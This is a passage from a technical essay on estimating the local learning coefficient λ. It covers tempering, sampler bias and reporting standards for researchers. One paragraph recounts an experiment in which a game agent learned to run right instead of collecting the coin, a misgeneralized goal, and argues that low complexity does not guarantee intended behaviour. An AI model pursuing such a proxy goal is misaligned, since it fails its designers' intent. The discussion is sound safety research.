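This argument supports η = 1 when comparing loss with complexity, since multiplying the data's code length by 0.25 no longer gives the length of a message that conveys the data. It also gives β a clear role, which is to set the tolerance. A researcher who wants to know how far a network can be compressed at an excess loss of 0.01 nats should sample networks whose loss is about 0.01 nats higher, whatever the size of the training set.

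Critics can accept all of this and still reject the inference that a simple network is safe, because a low λ does not imply that a network does what its designers intended. Levine discusses an experiment by Langosco and co-authors in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept heading right, which may well have been a simpler rule than collecting the coin.

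The exchange rate shows why tempering could make this problem worse. Suppose a few training episodes place the coin elsewhere, so that "move right" has a loss 0.001 nats per observation higher than "go to the coin", and suppose the shortcut's λ is lower by 10. The ordinary posterior would favor the shortcut until about 117,000 observations, but at η = 0.25 it would favor it until about 467,000. A smaller exponent reduces the weight of all evidence, including the rare evidence against a shortcut.

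Another objection is that λ depends on how a network represents functions as well as on the functions themselves. If a model has excess loss w² and the weight w is replaced by u³, the model can still express all the same functions, but the excess loss becomes u⁶ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Preferring low λ therefore partly means preferring whatever the architecture makes degenerate. Lakkapragada mentions a possible case in a footnote, where a wide network intended to memorize a sine wave had a lower estimated λ than a regression on sines and cosines intended to generalize. He did not publish the data.

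Defenders can reply that λ was never meant to compare different architectures. Within one architecture, λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, which Cullen and colleagues count as an advantage over measures based on curvature alone. (The substitution w = u³ has no smooth inverse at zero.) This reply answers the objection for comparisons of checkpoints or training runs, but it does not explain why the degenerate functions of a particular architecture should be the intended ones. Levine poses a small version of that question as an open problem. He asks whether the exact solutions of lowest λ to a modular addition task all use the readable Fourier method that researchers have found in trained networks. The first case he considers worth trying has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

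The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the expected loss, and Chen and Murfet do not expect training to leave a language model's weights at one. They suggest that the weights may minimize a coarser loss that includes only the patterns the model has learned. If that is right, the estimate of the coefficient describes the coarser loss.

Leftover slope can also bias the estimate directly. If the training loss is approximately linear around the trained weights, with a gradient of length a, the tethered sampler drifts downhill and adds

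$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2a^2}{\gamma}$$

to the estimate. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a gradient of length 1 contributes only −0.33. At nβ = 100 with the same tether, it contributes −33. So a colder setting, which should bring the estimate closer to the true λ at a minimum, can make it worse away from one.

### What a defensible claim should report

A measured λ should come with the network's loss on the training data and on new data. Without the loss, a reader cannot tell whether a network is simple because it fits the data efficiently or because it has learned very little. A comparison of two networks should also give the standard deviation of their loss differences on individual observations. If it is 1 nat, about 4 million new observations are needed before a difference of 0.001 nats in mean loss is twice its standard error. With fewer, it may be unclear which network is more accurate, let alone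 whether the improvement justifies an increase of 10 in λ.

Researchers should report nβ as a number, along with the tether, step size and length of the sampling run. A reader given only "β = 1/log n" may not know which n they used, especially for text, where an observation could be a word, a passage or a document. With nβ, the reader can also divide the estimate by it to get the tolerated loss, which is often easier to interpret than λ.

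A temperature sweep should cover at least the range over which the researcher wants the conclusion to hold. For a claim about the value of λ, the estimate should level off as nβ rises. For a claim that ranks networks, their curves should not cross. The researcher should repeat the sweep with different tethers, because a strong tether can keep the estimate low and a slope in the loss can make it fall. If the estimate never levels off, the researcher can still report the network's complexity at each tolerated loss.

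Evidence on the variance condition matters most when a researcher uses the measurement to make a claim about free energy or Bayesian prediction. The main check available is whether the functional variance keeps growing on larger subsets of the data. A researcher making a claim about a posterior also has to state η and explain the choice, since the complexity ranking of the same two networks can reverse between η = 1 and a coarsened posterior.

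Whatever the exponent, a claim about training needs evidence from training runs. These runs should measure how often networks trained from different random starting points reach the low-λ solution, and whether this changes with the step size and batch size. Varying both could also test whether 2B/(sg) predicts which solution training reaches.
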